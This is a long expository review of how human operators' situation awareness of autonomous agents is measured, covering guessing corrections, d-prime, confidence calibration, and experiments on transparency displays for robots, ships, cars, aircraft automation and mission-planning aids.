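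The reply is right, but the score over eight questions can establish only that people with the fuller display know more of the facts on the researcher's list. The size of the gain depends on how many of those facts appear only on the fuller display. If the list had one typical hazard question instead of three, the gap between the status and zone displays would fall from about 17 points to about 9. The researcher therefore needs to justify the list using the task analysis, and scores for each question are more informative than an average.

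The eight-question scores also need the same answer key for every group. If the published averages count "I don't know" as correct for students without the zones, then their 31 per cent on the "why" question is how often they said they didn't know, and it makes little sense to compare that with the 86 per cent who could name the cause. A test of what people know about the robot should give no credit for "I don't know" in any group.

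The five-question score can show whether the extra information helped or hindered people in keeping track of what everyone could see. The averages suggest it had little effect, but with only 15 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in scores.

Neither score distinguishes operators who understand the robot from those who are only reading a colour off the map. Telling them apart requires questions that no display answers directly, such as whether the battery would have dropped if the robot had gone round the red ground.

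The report's abstract says that the probes produced no significant differences between displays, but it omits a combined test of four of the questions that was significant (p = 0.014). None of the follow-up comparisons between pairs of displays was significant. Both results can hold because a combined test can pick up a pattern of small differences that run in different directions. For example, students with the status display did best at saying which resources were green, while those with the zone display did best at saying which had fallen most recently. The combined result suggests that the displays affected the answers, but doesn't identify which display helped with what.

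Boyce and colleagues count the result as partial support for their prediction that awareness would rise with each level of information. That reading is hard to defend, because the averages over the four questions were 78, 78 and 76 per cent. A further test found no significant difference between the zone and projection displays. The researchers left the "why" question out of the comparison of all three displays because the status display lacked the answer, and out of the further test because its scores were so close to those for the last-hazard question. They therefore never ran a significance test on the only question about reasons, although the experiment was about the value of showing reasons. They say that the small sample makes the results more suitable as a pilot study. Later experiments with the robot used other designs.

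### Correcting for guessing

Someone who knows nothing will get about half of a set of true/false statements right, and about a quarter of a set of questions with four options. The usual correction assumes that people either know an answer or guess evenly among all the options. If *p* is the proportion correct and *k* the number of options, the estimated proportion that the person knew is

(*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

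Corrected for guessing, a score of 65 per cent on true/false statements becomes (0.65 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 30 per cent. With four options, the same score becomes (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 53 per cent. If the questions about an agent's plans were true/false and those about its sensors had four options, a researcher who saw uncorrected scores of 65 per cent on both might wrongly conclude that operators knew as much about the plans as about the sensors.

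The correction doesn't change the ranking of people who have answered all of the same questions in the same format. Its assumption is also crude, because it doesn't account for partial knowledge or for a habit of answering "true" when in doubt. An operator who can rule out two of four options, for example, has some knowledge and a 50 per cent chance of guessing right.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates *sensitivity*, which is how well an operator tells true statements from false ones, from *bias*, which is how readily they say yes whether or not a statement is true. It assumes that true statements seem more convincing on average, but that some false statements seem more convincing than some true ones. It also assumes that the operator accepts every statement that seems convincing enough to pass some threshold. A lower threshold leads to more hits (true statements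 accepted) but also more false alarms (false statements accepted).

The usual measure of sensitivity is d-prime (*d′*), the distance between the averages for true and false statements in units of standard deviation. To calculate it, the researcher converts the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F* into *z*-scores, which are positions on the standard normal curve:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

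A sensitivity of zero means that the person cannot tell true from false. A common measure of bias is the criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is zero for someone with no bias, negative for a bias towards yes and positive for a bias towards no.

Suppose an operator judges 10 true and 10 false statements about a robot, and accepts 9 of the true ones and 6 of the false ones. The operator is right about 9 true and 4 false statements, or 65 per cent of the 20. *H* is 0.9 and *F* is 0.6, so *d′* is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.03, and *c* is about −0.77. The table compares this operator, A, with two others who also score 65 per cent.

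| Operator | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1.03 | +0.77 |
| C | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.78 | −0.14 |

A and B can tell true statements from false ones equally well, but they would make different mistakes at work, because A believes most of what anyone says about the robot and B doubts even what is true. C has little bias but is somewhat worse at telling the statements apart, which the percentage correct doesn't show.

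McGuinness found a real case of this in the military exercise. Participants from five countries judged five statements about a fictional crisis every two hours, and 45 of them judged at least 100 statements. One national team had only average sensitivity, although its hit rate of 81 per cent, against an average of 68 for the other four teams, made it seem the most aware. It also had the highest false alarm rate, 45 per cent, and was the only team biased towards answering "true". McGuinness leaves open whether such a bias reflects how people treat information in general or only how they answer this kind of question.

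If most of the true statements about an agent are reassuring ("the robot has detected the obstacle") and most of the false ones are alarming, an operator who simply trusts the agent will appear to have high sensitivity. Mixing reassuring and alarming statements evenly among both the true and the false ones prevents this trust from being scored as knowledge.

Small sets of questions make these measures unstable. If operator A had accepted 5 false statements instead of 6, *d′* would have risen from 1.03 to 1.28. Edgar and colleagues regard 20 statements per scenario as the minimum. Even with 20 statements, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for A's *d′* runs from about −0.3 to 2.3. That is too wide to judge an individual, though 20 statements may be enough to compare the averages of large groups.

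*d′* also has no finite value for someone who accepts every true statement or rejects every false one, unless the researcher adjusts the rates, and the choice of adjustment affects the result. Partly for this reason, Edgar and colleagues prefer *A′*, which runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing. Operators A and B would score 0.77, and C would score 0.73. *A′* has its own assumptions, and Edgar and colleagues accept that no measure is perfect.

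### Confidence ratings

A wrong answer matters more when the operator is sure of it, because an unsure operator can check the display. A researcher can ask for a confidence rating after each answer and subtract the proportion correct from the average confidence. An operator who is right 65 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 90 per cent is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

The subtraction makes sense only if the ratings are probabilities. For true/false statements, the scale should run from 50 per cent, a pure guess, to 100. McGuinness converted five verbal levels, from "very low" to "very high", into numbers. The team that leaned towards "true" was underconfident by 26 points, but the exact figure depends on the conversion.

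Confidence ratings can also match accuracy on average without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For example, two operators might each be right on 13 of 20 statements. One gives every answer 65 per cent confidence. The other gives 73 per cent to the right answers and 50 per cent to the wrong ones, which also averages about 65. Both appear perfectly calibrated on average, but only the second operator can tell which answers to check. The researcher should therefore also compare each person's confidence when right with their confidence when wrong.

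People can remain confident after they lose awareness of a situation. Edgar and colleagues had people learn from feedback which abstract images belonged to a category, then changed the category halfway through without telling them. Accuracy dropped at once, and confidence fell slightly later. In another experiment, participants looked at street photographs and had to learn which people counted as a threat. After the rule changed, their accuracy fell but their confidence stayed roughly level. The researchers suspect that people's existing ideas about terrorists kept them confident. The tasks were artificial, and the researchers excluded many participants who had not learned the original rule, but an operator could similarly remain confident when a familiar robot starts to behave differently after a software update.

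### How well probe measures hold up

The 2026 meta-review recommends SAGAT as current best practice and finds that probes have the strongest evidence of validity among the four families of measures it compares. Much of this evidence comes from testing whether SAGAT detects differences that researchers expect, such as those between experts and novices or between two displays. SAGAT detected them in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used freezes as intended, had enough participants and analysed questions separately or by level. For SPAM, the best-known live-probe method, the figure was 64 per cent, and its scores were also related to workload.

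These percentages are limited evidence of how well a measure works. They show how often it finds a difference where researchers expected one (hits), but not how often it finds one where none exists (false alarms). Published studies may also have better questions than unpublished ones, according to the meta-review.

The main evidence comes from two reviews by Endsley, who devised SAGAT. In the meta-review, Endsley considers this conflict of interest less worrying because the more than 200 underlying studies come from many different researchers. The meta-review also includes a warning from Bakdash and colleagues (2020) that selecting results by statistical significance can exaggerate how well SAGAT predicts performance. The case for probes is still much stronger than the case for self-ratings, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

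There is less evidence on reliability. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly the answers to different questions correlate, and researchers often look for a value of at least 0.70. One study of nursing students reported alphas between 0.37 and 0.72. Edgar and colleagues obtained a value of about zero on a similar measure for their firefighting statements.

Low values are not necessarily a fault, because a good set of questions covers facts that an operator may know separately. A firefighter may know about the asbestos roof but not about the stored goods. A more suitable check would be to write two sets of questions from the same task analysis, give both to the same operators under the same conditions, and see whether the same people do well on each. Researchers can do this only if they have access to the questions, which is one reason the meta-review recommends always publishing them.

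## Whether transparency displays raise awareness of the agent

Boyce and colleagues' early experiment with the supply robot could not show whether a fuller display makes people more aware of an agent, partly because none of its questions concerned the future. In later experiments, researchers asked people directly about the robot's reasons and projections, and other researchers have tested ships' navigators, Army pilots and people watching a self-driving car. Fuller displays have usually improved some scores, but which ones depends heavily on what the display adds, what the questions cover and how busy people are.

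### Predictions from the supply robot

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, compared four displays for the robot. Each display after the first included everything in the previous one and added something new. Participants followed the robot's progress along a route with obstacles while watching for a target object.

| Display | What it added |
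|---|---|
| Basic | The robot's location, goal and resources, and what it had detected of the terrain and the squad |
| Reasons | An icon for the main factor behind its action, such as saving time or resources |
| Predictions | An icon for the predicted outcome, with one to three red blocks for the expected cost |
| Uncertainty | Half-transparent blocks for possible extra costs, and larger, fainter areas round hazards whose position was uncertain |

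When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about its status, its reasoning and its projected outcomes. In a 2017 review, Bhaskara reports no difference between the displays in scores on the status questions. Participants scored highest on the reasoning questions with the predictions display, and significantly higher than with the reasons display. They also scored significantly higher on projected outcomes with the predictions display than with either the basic or the reasons display.

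*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports the same kind of gain among 60 participants who monitored the robot while watching a virtual environment for threats, and no difference in workload. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* summarises the 2017 experiment and lists the same significant comparisons, including those for trust, that Bhaskara lists for the 2016 paper. The 2016 and 2017 papers may describe the same participants, so it is safer not to count them as independent confirmations.

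The summary gives two effect sizes, 0.061 and 0.066, but attaches both to the result for reasoning, so it is unclear which belongs to projection. Either would mean that the display accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Each participant used all four displays, in an order that varied from person to person. This makes the comparison more sensitive than one between separate groups, but it may also have shrunk the differences, because someone who had used the predictions display could have remembered what the robot tended to predict when they moved on to a simpler one.

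The projection result is less impressive than it sounds, because people with the predictions display could count the red blocks, whereas people with a simpler display had to work out the cost themselves. The gain shows that people noticed the icon and remembered it during the pause, which is useful to know because Boyce's students hardly used the predictions on their display. But it doesn't show that anyone became better at foreseeing when the robot would be wrong.

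The result for reasoning is more interesting because both displays in that comparison showed the reasons. Predictions may help people make sense of those reasons. For example, someone who sees that a detour will take a long time can work out that the robot is probably saving another resource, such as battery power.

Bhaskara reports no significant difference in comprehension between the basic display and the one that added only the reasons icon. This doesn't fit the SAT model well, since information about an agent's reasoning is supposed to support comprehension. The basic display may explain the result. According to the 2018 summary, it already showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, so people who used it had some information about the robot's reasons.

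Bhaskara takes the results for the uncertainty display as a sign that too much information can do harm. However, they did not differ significantly from the results for the predictions display, so the experiment shows only that the extra information brought no detectable benefit. The questions may also have missed a benefit, because they covered status, reasons and projected outcomes rather than uncertainty. "How costly does the robot expect this detour to be?" has the same answer whether or not the robot's estimate is certain. To find out whether people take in uncertainty, a researcher would have to ask how firm the estimate is, or what else might happen.

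Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) later varied both the depth of the robot's information and its reliability. According to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, the deeper display showed the factors underlying the surface information but did not improve awareness, possibly because people had no use for those factors. In the squad-member experiments, participants watched the robot but did not have to intervene, so knowing the cause of a detour could not change what they did.

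### Navigators and a collision-avoidance system

The experiment that followed the ship displays described earlier gives clearer evidence of a benefit. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

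Navigators' awareness improved with transparency, and their workload did not increase. Complex traffic lowered overall awareness, but with the fuller displays it did not reduce navigators' comprehension of the system's reasoning.

In a simple encounter, a navigator can often infer from the collision rules why the agent turned. In heavy traffic, any of several vessels might be the reason, and a display that marks the relevant one saves the navigator from guessing. A test with only simple encounters could therefore miss most of the benefit of showing reasons.

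The navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Even the most basic display showed these decisions and actions, so adding the reasoning seems to have slowed the navigators' understanding of information they would have had without it. Van de Merwe and colleagues caution developers about using such displays in time-critical work. A delay of a few seconds may be harmless when two ships are still miles apart, but not when a pilot has to take over at once.

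If people can study a display for as long as they like, some of the improvement in their awareness scores may come from the longer time they spend on it. Giving everyone the same short viewing time would show how much a busy supervisor could pick up at a glance, and a different display might then score best.

The displays were also probably better than average. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports that the team developed them over several rounds, with workshops involving five navigators. The experiment is good evidence that carefully designed displays can help trained people whose main job is to understand the agent, but weaker evidence that adding a display to an already crowded bridge would help.

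### A self-driving car that behaves unexpectedly

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from a real car in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. The car's planner, the software that chooses its path, is a neural network whose decisions people cannot normally interpret. The researchers rebuilt the last part of the network so that it scores each possible path against labelled situations, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to cyclist", and then chooses a path using only those scores. The driver sees the scores as percentages.

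During tests on a private track, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the score for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The safety driver noticed the low score and began to switch on the automation at lower speeds. The researchers later found that they had not set up the planner to receive data about cyclists, and that a separate emergency system had been braking. The display was the only hint to people in the car that the planner had not registered the cyclist they could see.

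The researchers then drove the car on public roads in Las Vegas and used the recordings in an online study with 100 participants. They used freeze probes to measure awareness with and without the explanations. The explanations improved awareness in surprising situations and did not reduce it in unsurprising ones.

When a car stops at a red light, people can see why. An explanation can add something only when the scene suggests the wrong reason for the car's behavior, or none at all. Most moments in ordinary driving are unsurprising, so a test that averages answers to randomly timed questions could make a useful explanation look worthless.

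On data held back from training, only 23 per cent of the labels the system assigned were correct about the road. A label that is wrong about the road can still correctly explain what the planner did. If the planner brakes because it has mistaken an empty stretch of road for a stopped vehicle, "Approaching stopped vehicle" explains the braking even though no vehicle is there. A person who takes the label as a fact about the road would understand the agent better but the surroundings worse. Asking about the agent and the surroundings separately would reveal this, but a single awareness score might not.

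The online participants had no car to control and no other work to do. The study is therefore evidence that the explanations are informative, but it doesn't establish that a driver in traffic would have time to use them.

### Army aviators and an extra panel

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) come to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They recommend that Army aircraft hide the automation's workings by default during demanding flight and show them only on request or in training. Their results don't support this as well as their summary suggests.

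The participants were 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. In a simple desktop simulation, they had to put out warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel between tanks, all at once. Software estimated their workload from the combination of tasks in progress. It could take over a task when the estimate rose above one threshold and give a task back when the estimate fell below another.

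Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In two, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds, and offered some control over how the software made its choices. In the other two, the "opaque" sessions, the aviators saw only the switches for automating each job. The handover of jobs also varied. In *voluntary* sessions, the software coloured a switch to suggest a change and the aviator decided whether to make it. In *forced* sessions, the software made the change itself. The simulation froze during each session for questions at Endsley's three levels. These are the mean scores in per cent.

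| Session | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No panel, forced | 62 | 70 | 21 |
| No panel, voluntary | 51 | 85 | 36 |
| Panel, forced | 66 | 57 | 72 |
| Panel, voluntary | 60 | 82 | 54 |

Comprehension scores averaged about 78 per cent without the panel and 70 per cent with it, while projection scores averaged about 29 per cent without it and 63 per cent with it. Vogl and colleagues conclude that both were better without the panel, but the scores support this only for comprehension.

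A misprint is unlikely to explain this, because another of their analyses agrees with the scores. That analysis calculated the weighted combination of awareness measures that best separated sessions with the panel from sessions without it. Comprehension had a positive weight and projection a negative one, and sessions without the panel scored higher, as expected if the panel lowered comprehension and raised projection.

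The size of the projection gain is still doubtful. In forced sessions without the panel, the mean score was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation was 0.41. With a mean that low, the standard deviation can be that large only if nearly everyone scored 0 or 1. In the other three sessions, the standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.24, so many people must have scored in between. The questions or the scoring may therefore have differed between sessions, in which case the gap of about 35 points doesn't measure the effect of the panel alone.

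The published sample questions also don't match what the panel showed. The example for projection is "How many seconds until the next subjective workload prompt?" The aviators rated their workload at these prompts, which came every 30 seconds. The question is therefore about the experiment's timetable rather than what the automation would do next. A better question for this panel would be whether the workload estimate was about to cross a threshold, or which job the software would take over if it did.

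The example comprehension question is which tasks the software had automated at any point in the previous round. The switches showed the aviators this whether or not they had the panel. The question is also about what happened rather than why, so in the earlier grid it would count as a question about the agent's state. To test understanding of the automation, the researchers could have asked why it took over the radio but not the fuel.

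Comprehension averaged 84 per cent in voluntary sessions and 64 per cent in forced ones. This difference of about 20 points is much larger than the 8-point difference between having and not having the panel. Much of it probably arises because people who turn on automation themselves already know what they have automated. Vogl and colleagues take the difference as evidence that voluntary handovers preserve understanding, but people could also score higher by remembering which buttons they pressed, without understanding the automation any better.

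The panel may still have reduced comprehension. The difference was only 3 points in voluntary sessions but 13 in forced sessions. When the software changed a switch without asking, the aviators had to notice the change while doing their remaining jobs, and the panel gave them one more place to look. Losing track of which jobs the automation has taken over is more serious than misjudging when the next prompt is due, because the pilot may leave a job undone.

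The claim that the panel raised workload is weaker. The aviators' average rating on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, was about 61 both with and without the panel. The claim depends mainly on a measure of how efficiently people combined their tasks and on their scores for the warning lights. The researchers reversed the sign of both measures so that a higher number would mean a higher workload. The efficiency figures were −0.62 and −0.64 without the panel and −0.76 and −0.83 with it, which means workload was higher without the panel. The warning-light figures also indicate higher workload without it. The researchers appear to have misread the direction of their scale.

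The study also treated frequent glances back to the tracking and fuel tasks as a sign of good awareness, and found fewer of them when the panel was on screen. Any extra display takes some glances from the others, so their number would fall even if the panel were very informative. Scored questions give a better idea of whether the lost glances mattered.

### When people have other things to watch

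The aviators had four jobs besides monitoring the automation, whereas the navigators only had to interpret the agent. This may explain some of the difference in their results, and experiments in nuclear control rooms suggest that where the information appears also matters.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* summarises three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed operators. In the first, new displays showed the activity of individual automatic components, partly by marking it next to the components on the existing plant displays. The displays showed what equipment had failed but not why. The operators' ratings of their own awareness did not improve. In the second experiment, the system also gave spoken feedback. Ratings rose when this feedback included the cause of a failure, but not when it described only the automation's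 behaviour.

Self-ratings are weak evidence of what operators knew, but the contrast is useful because it separates information about causes from information about behaviour. Most experiments change the amount and type of information together, so they cannot show which one caused the difference.

In the third experiment, an agent started up a whole plant from cold. Separate displays showed which part of the sequence the agent was carrying out, any alerts, and its past and planned actions. Operators with the new displays scored no higher on the Process Overview Measure, a set of questions about recent changes in the plant, and detected fewer deviations in the process.

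Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest in their review that the operators lacked the capacity to watch the plant and the agent together, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The result may also depend on what the test measured. Operators without the new displays had to follow the agent by watching temperatures, pressures and other readings, which would have kept them informed about the plant. Operators with the displays could follow the agent directly, so they may have known more about the agent and less about the plant. The test questions covered only the plant, so they could reveal only the poorer knowledge of the plant.

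A search-and-rescue experiment set in the video game Minecraft has a similar difficulty. Its 61 participants watched video from a robot searching a collapsed building and reported victims, hazards and the reasons the robot stopped. One group had a live map and status icons, such as one that lit up when the robot was stuck. A second group could question the robot about its situation, and a third had both aids. A comparison group had only a fixed map and a robot that answered questions about its location. The three better-informed groups all scored significantly higher on "situation awareness" than the comparison group but did not differ significantly from one another.

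Participants earned points for correct reports during the task, so the score mixes awareness with performance. Most of the points were for reports about the building, and reports about the robot's stoppages could earn only 10 of the 52 points in the first mission and 30 of the 118 in the second. Still, the experiment suggests that people who can ask a robot why it has stopped may gain little from also seeing status icons. A test of agent awareness would need a separate score for the stoppages.

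A display's advantage over others can depend on how difficult the situation is, and it doesn't always shrink as difficulty increases. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (2025) used freeze probes to compare three displays for a partly automated car. In simple driving scenarios, one display gave better comprehension and prediction than the other two. In scenarios of medium complexity, the three did not differ significantly. In the most complex scenarios, that same display and one other performed similarly, and both outperformed the third.

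The display's effect probably depends on how much of the extra demand it can relieve, which the label "high workload" does not specify. In the ship experiment, heavier traffic made it harder to work out the reason for a manoeuvre, and the display supplied that reason. In the aviation experiment, the demand came from monitoring lights, radio calls and fuel tanks, and a panel of workload thresholds did not make that easier.

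### What the reviews add

Bhaskara found that only one of five transparency experiments, the 2016 squad-member study, had measured situation awareness. The others measured variables such as trust, workload and whether people accepted an agent's advice. A display can improve people's decisions by recommending the right option more persuasively, without improving their understanding of the agent. Bhaskara therefore recommended that future studies measure awareness directly, along with people's understanding of how the agent works.

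Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely, for studies published between 2000 and the start of 2021. Of the nine that measured awareness, five reported an improvement on at least one measure or in at least one experiment, and four found none. The improvements included the ones for the supply robot and for the nuclear operators who heard the causes of failures. Two papers reported better awareness when drones displayed changes to their flight paths or described their own capabilities.

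The review's evidence is weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract describes a promising effect on awareness both for people who supervise agents and for people who respond to an agent's proposals, but only one study of the second group measured awareness. In that study, of a helicopter crew working with drones, awareness improved with transparency when measured with freeze probes but not when participants rated their own awareness.

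This disagreement is a good reason to treat findings of "no effect" differently depending on how awareness was measured. People may learn more about the agent without feeling better informed, or may realise how much they had been missing and so rate themselves no higher. A study that used only self-ratings could miss a real gain.

A more recent meta-analysis, by Sargent and colleagues, found that transparency significantly increased awareness overall. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, report that the meta-analysis covered several different kinds of transparency, including the raw data behind an agent's advice, the agent's confidence in its own accuracy, and instruction in how its algorithms work. The positive average across these kinds supports giving people information about automation in general, but a particular panel may not help and would still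 need to be tested with the people who will use it.

### Displays that share a label

The studies disagree partly because they use the same labels for different information. In Bhaskara's five studies, "high transparency" meant predicted outcomes in some and uncertainty in another. In a study of convoy routes, it meant the age of the report behind a recommendation. For example, the display might show that dense fog had been reported in the area an hour earlier. The age of a report could help someone decide whether to believe it, but it would be of little use in answering a question about where the convoy was heading.

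A more transparent display can also add almost no new information. In one robot-navigation experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, a robot gave messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left." The fuller version added that the turn was meant to avoid a collision, which counted as a projection. Unsurprisingly, this did not improve awareness, because almost anyone would have understood the purpose of the turn already.

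Sample size also explains some of the mixed results. The studies in the 17-study review had between 10 and 176 participants. An experiment with 15 people in each of two groups has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a medium difference between displays (half a standard deviation) at the 5 per cent significance level. Four such experiments could easily produce one positive result and three null ones even if the display helped equally in all of them.

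The type of participant also matters, but its effect is not consistent. Twelve of the 17 studies used people without expertise in the task, usually students or local residents. Novices may gain more from a display because they cannot infer the agent's reasons from the scene, or less because they don't know what the reasons imply. Among the experts, navigators benefited clearly from fuller displays, while nuclear operators benefited in one experiment out of three, so expertise alone doesn't explain the pattern. None of the comparisons described here tested the effect of expertise directly by giving experts and novices the same displays and questions.

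Van de Merwe and colleagues found that all 17 studies compared displays that each added information to the one before. If people do better with reasons and predictions than with reasons alone, this comparison doesn't show whether they needed the reasons. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested Chen and colleagues' idea that operators under time pressure could do without the reasons.

Researchers could test this with four displays: the agent's actions alone, actions with reasons, actions with predictions, and all three. Some questions should be about facts that every display shows, to test whether the added information distracts people. Others should be about the reasons and predictions, to test whether people take them in. The rest should have answers that appear on no display, such as what the agent would do if a bridge on its route were closed. If reasons help people understand the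 agent, and don't just give them something to repeat, people who saw reasons should answer these last questions better.

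## What transparency displays cost, and whether awareness improves decisions

A display can improve operators' understanding of an agent and still be a poor display, because reading it takes time and effort and may not make them better at their job, which is to allow the agent's good actions and stop its bad ones. An awareness score doesn't measure the time and effort or the quality of the decisions. The percentage of correct decisions isn't enough either, because an operator who accepts everything from an agent that is right 75 per cent of the time will score 75 per cent without reading the display. Researchers need to report separately how often operators accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

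### Choosing between an agent's plans

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent agent transparency in human–agent teaming for Multi-UxV management*, had people direct several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The simplest display showed only the plans. A fuller one added the agent's reasons, such as each vehicle's speed and coverage, and the fullest also showed what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect speed. The table gives the results that Bhaskara reports, with sensitivity (*d′*) estimated from the group averages.

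| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 |

Decision times and workload ratings did not differ between the displays. The statements about uncertainty hardly changed how often people accepted good advice, but they raised the rate at which people rejected bad advice by 14 points. Measuring only correct acceptances would have missed this benefit.

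Stowers and colleagues found in a similar experiment that displays with more information improved decisions but slowed them. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) lists the experiment among studies that found no increase in decision time, so the delay is less certain than the improvement. According to Bhaskara, in an early report of the experiment, the display that included uncertainty had the highest rate of correct acceptance and the lowest usability ratings. The report gave no significance tests for either result, so the pattern may be due to chance.

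Extra information doesn't always help. Bhaskara also describes an experiment in which people chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot, trying to save fuel and battery power. People who saw the reasoning behind the route information spent longer at each checkpoint and used less fuel than those who did not. When they also saw predictions of how each route would affect the whole mission, people took no more time but used more fuel, though still less than those who saw neither the reasoning nor the predictions.

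### A convoy and the age of a report

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest case of a display that raised one kind of awareness without improving decisions. In the first experiment, 60 people each guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city on three missions, while watching for threats and answering messages from a commander. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes in all, six of them wrong. The commander's messages contained the information people needed to spot the wrong ones, such as a report of no activity in an area the agent suggested avoiding.

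One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. Another group also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third group saw both, plus how many hours earlier the agent had received the report behind the reason.

| Group | Bad suggestions accepted (of 6) | Good suggestions rejected (of 12) | Projection score | Trust (12–84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.9 | 58.6 |
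| With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 3.9 | 54.4 |
| With reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 6.2 | 61.6 |

Showing the agent's reason for a suggestion cut the number of bad suggestions that people accepted by about two thirds. Someone who knows that a suggestion is based on a possible bomb on a certain road can probably connect this with the commander's message that the road is clear. Adding the age of the report undid most of the gain. The people who saw the age still had the highest projection scores and the most trust in the agent, and the group that made the best decisions had the least trust in it.

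The awareness scores varied widely, from −12 to 16 or 17, and the upward trend across the groups was only just significant. The projection questions were about the convoy's future safety rather than what the agent would do, and the comprehension questions were about participants' reasons for their own choice of route. None of the questions described directly tested whether people understood why RoboLeader had made a suggestion, so better awareness of the agent may still improve decisions. But a designer who relied on the projection score alone would have chosen the worse of the two fuller displays.

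Wright and colleagues attribute the lost gain to *complacency*, meaning that people deferred to the agent because the age of the report was ambiguous. A four-hour-old report of a bomb might be out of date, or the bomb might still be there. But people who saw the age took an average of 7.9 seconds over the bad suggestions they accepted, against 6.1 seconds in the group that saw only the reason, so they may have thought about the age and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The remedy would then be to tell people what the age implies, whereas complacency calls for a way to get them to check the agent's suggestions.

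Counting how often people check would help to separate these explanations, because someone who accepts a bad plan without opening the relevant information has a different problem from someone who opens it and misreads it. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured both how often people verified automated advice and how accurate their decisions were.

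In their second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave 60 new participants more information. The map now showed hazards on the alternative route as well as the original one, and the agent's longer explanations included how it had weighed them. This time the explanations did not significantly change how many bad suggestions people accepted. The averages were 1.0 with no reason, 0.9 with reasons and 1.5 with the age of the reports.

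The second experiment's better map showed people the hazards on the new route, but the results don't suggest that it can substitute for an explanation. It made people warier of taking the route, and not much better at judging when to take it. In the groups that saw no reasons, the average number of good suggestions rejected rose from 0.85 of 12 in the first experiment to 3.75 in the second. Sensitivity, the ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, was almost the same in both experiments, at about 1.4 and 1.5 when calculated roughly from the averages. Bias shifted from a strong lean towards accepting suggestions to a slight lean towards rejecting them.

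### Accepting more good advice without catching more bad advice

The largest recent body of work on these decisions comes from Australia, where Shayne Loft and others have had students assign missions to uninhabited vehicles. In a typical experiment, by Tatasciore and colleagues in 2024, 131 participants each judged 200 missions. A decision aid recommended one of two vehicles after comparing their travel time, fuel consumption and ease of detection, and adjusting for conditions such as rain. Its recommendations were right 75 per cent of the time.

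The simpler display showed how much weight the aid gave to each factor. The fuller one also showed its calculations as bar graphs, with a symbol for each condition included. When the aid failed to account for rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful reader could catch the mistake. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so people couldn't simply reject every plan with a mistake.

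With the fuller display, people accepted more of the good advice, decided faster, rated their workload lower and trusted the aid more. Their sensitivity also rose. But they did not reject bad advice more often, even though the display now contained the evidence against it.

People can get better at telling good advice from bad and still accept as much bad advice as before. The figures below are invented to illustrate this pattern over 100 missions, with an aid that is right on 75 of them.

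| | Simpler display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 60 of 75 | 69 of 75 |
| Bad plans rejected | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 84 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.09 | 1.66 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.29 | −0.58 |

The fuller display helps operators tell good plans from bad ones, but it also makes them more inclined to accept plans. All of the improvement comes from accepting more good plans. If these operators had kept their earlier bias, then with the same sensitivity they would have accepted about 65 good plans and rejected about 18 bad ones. They would have made 83 correct decisions instead of 84, and three fewer bad plans would have been carried out.

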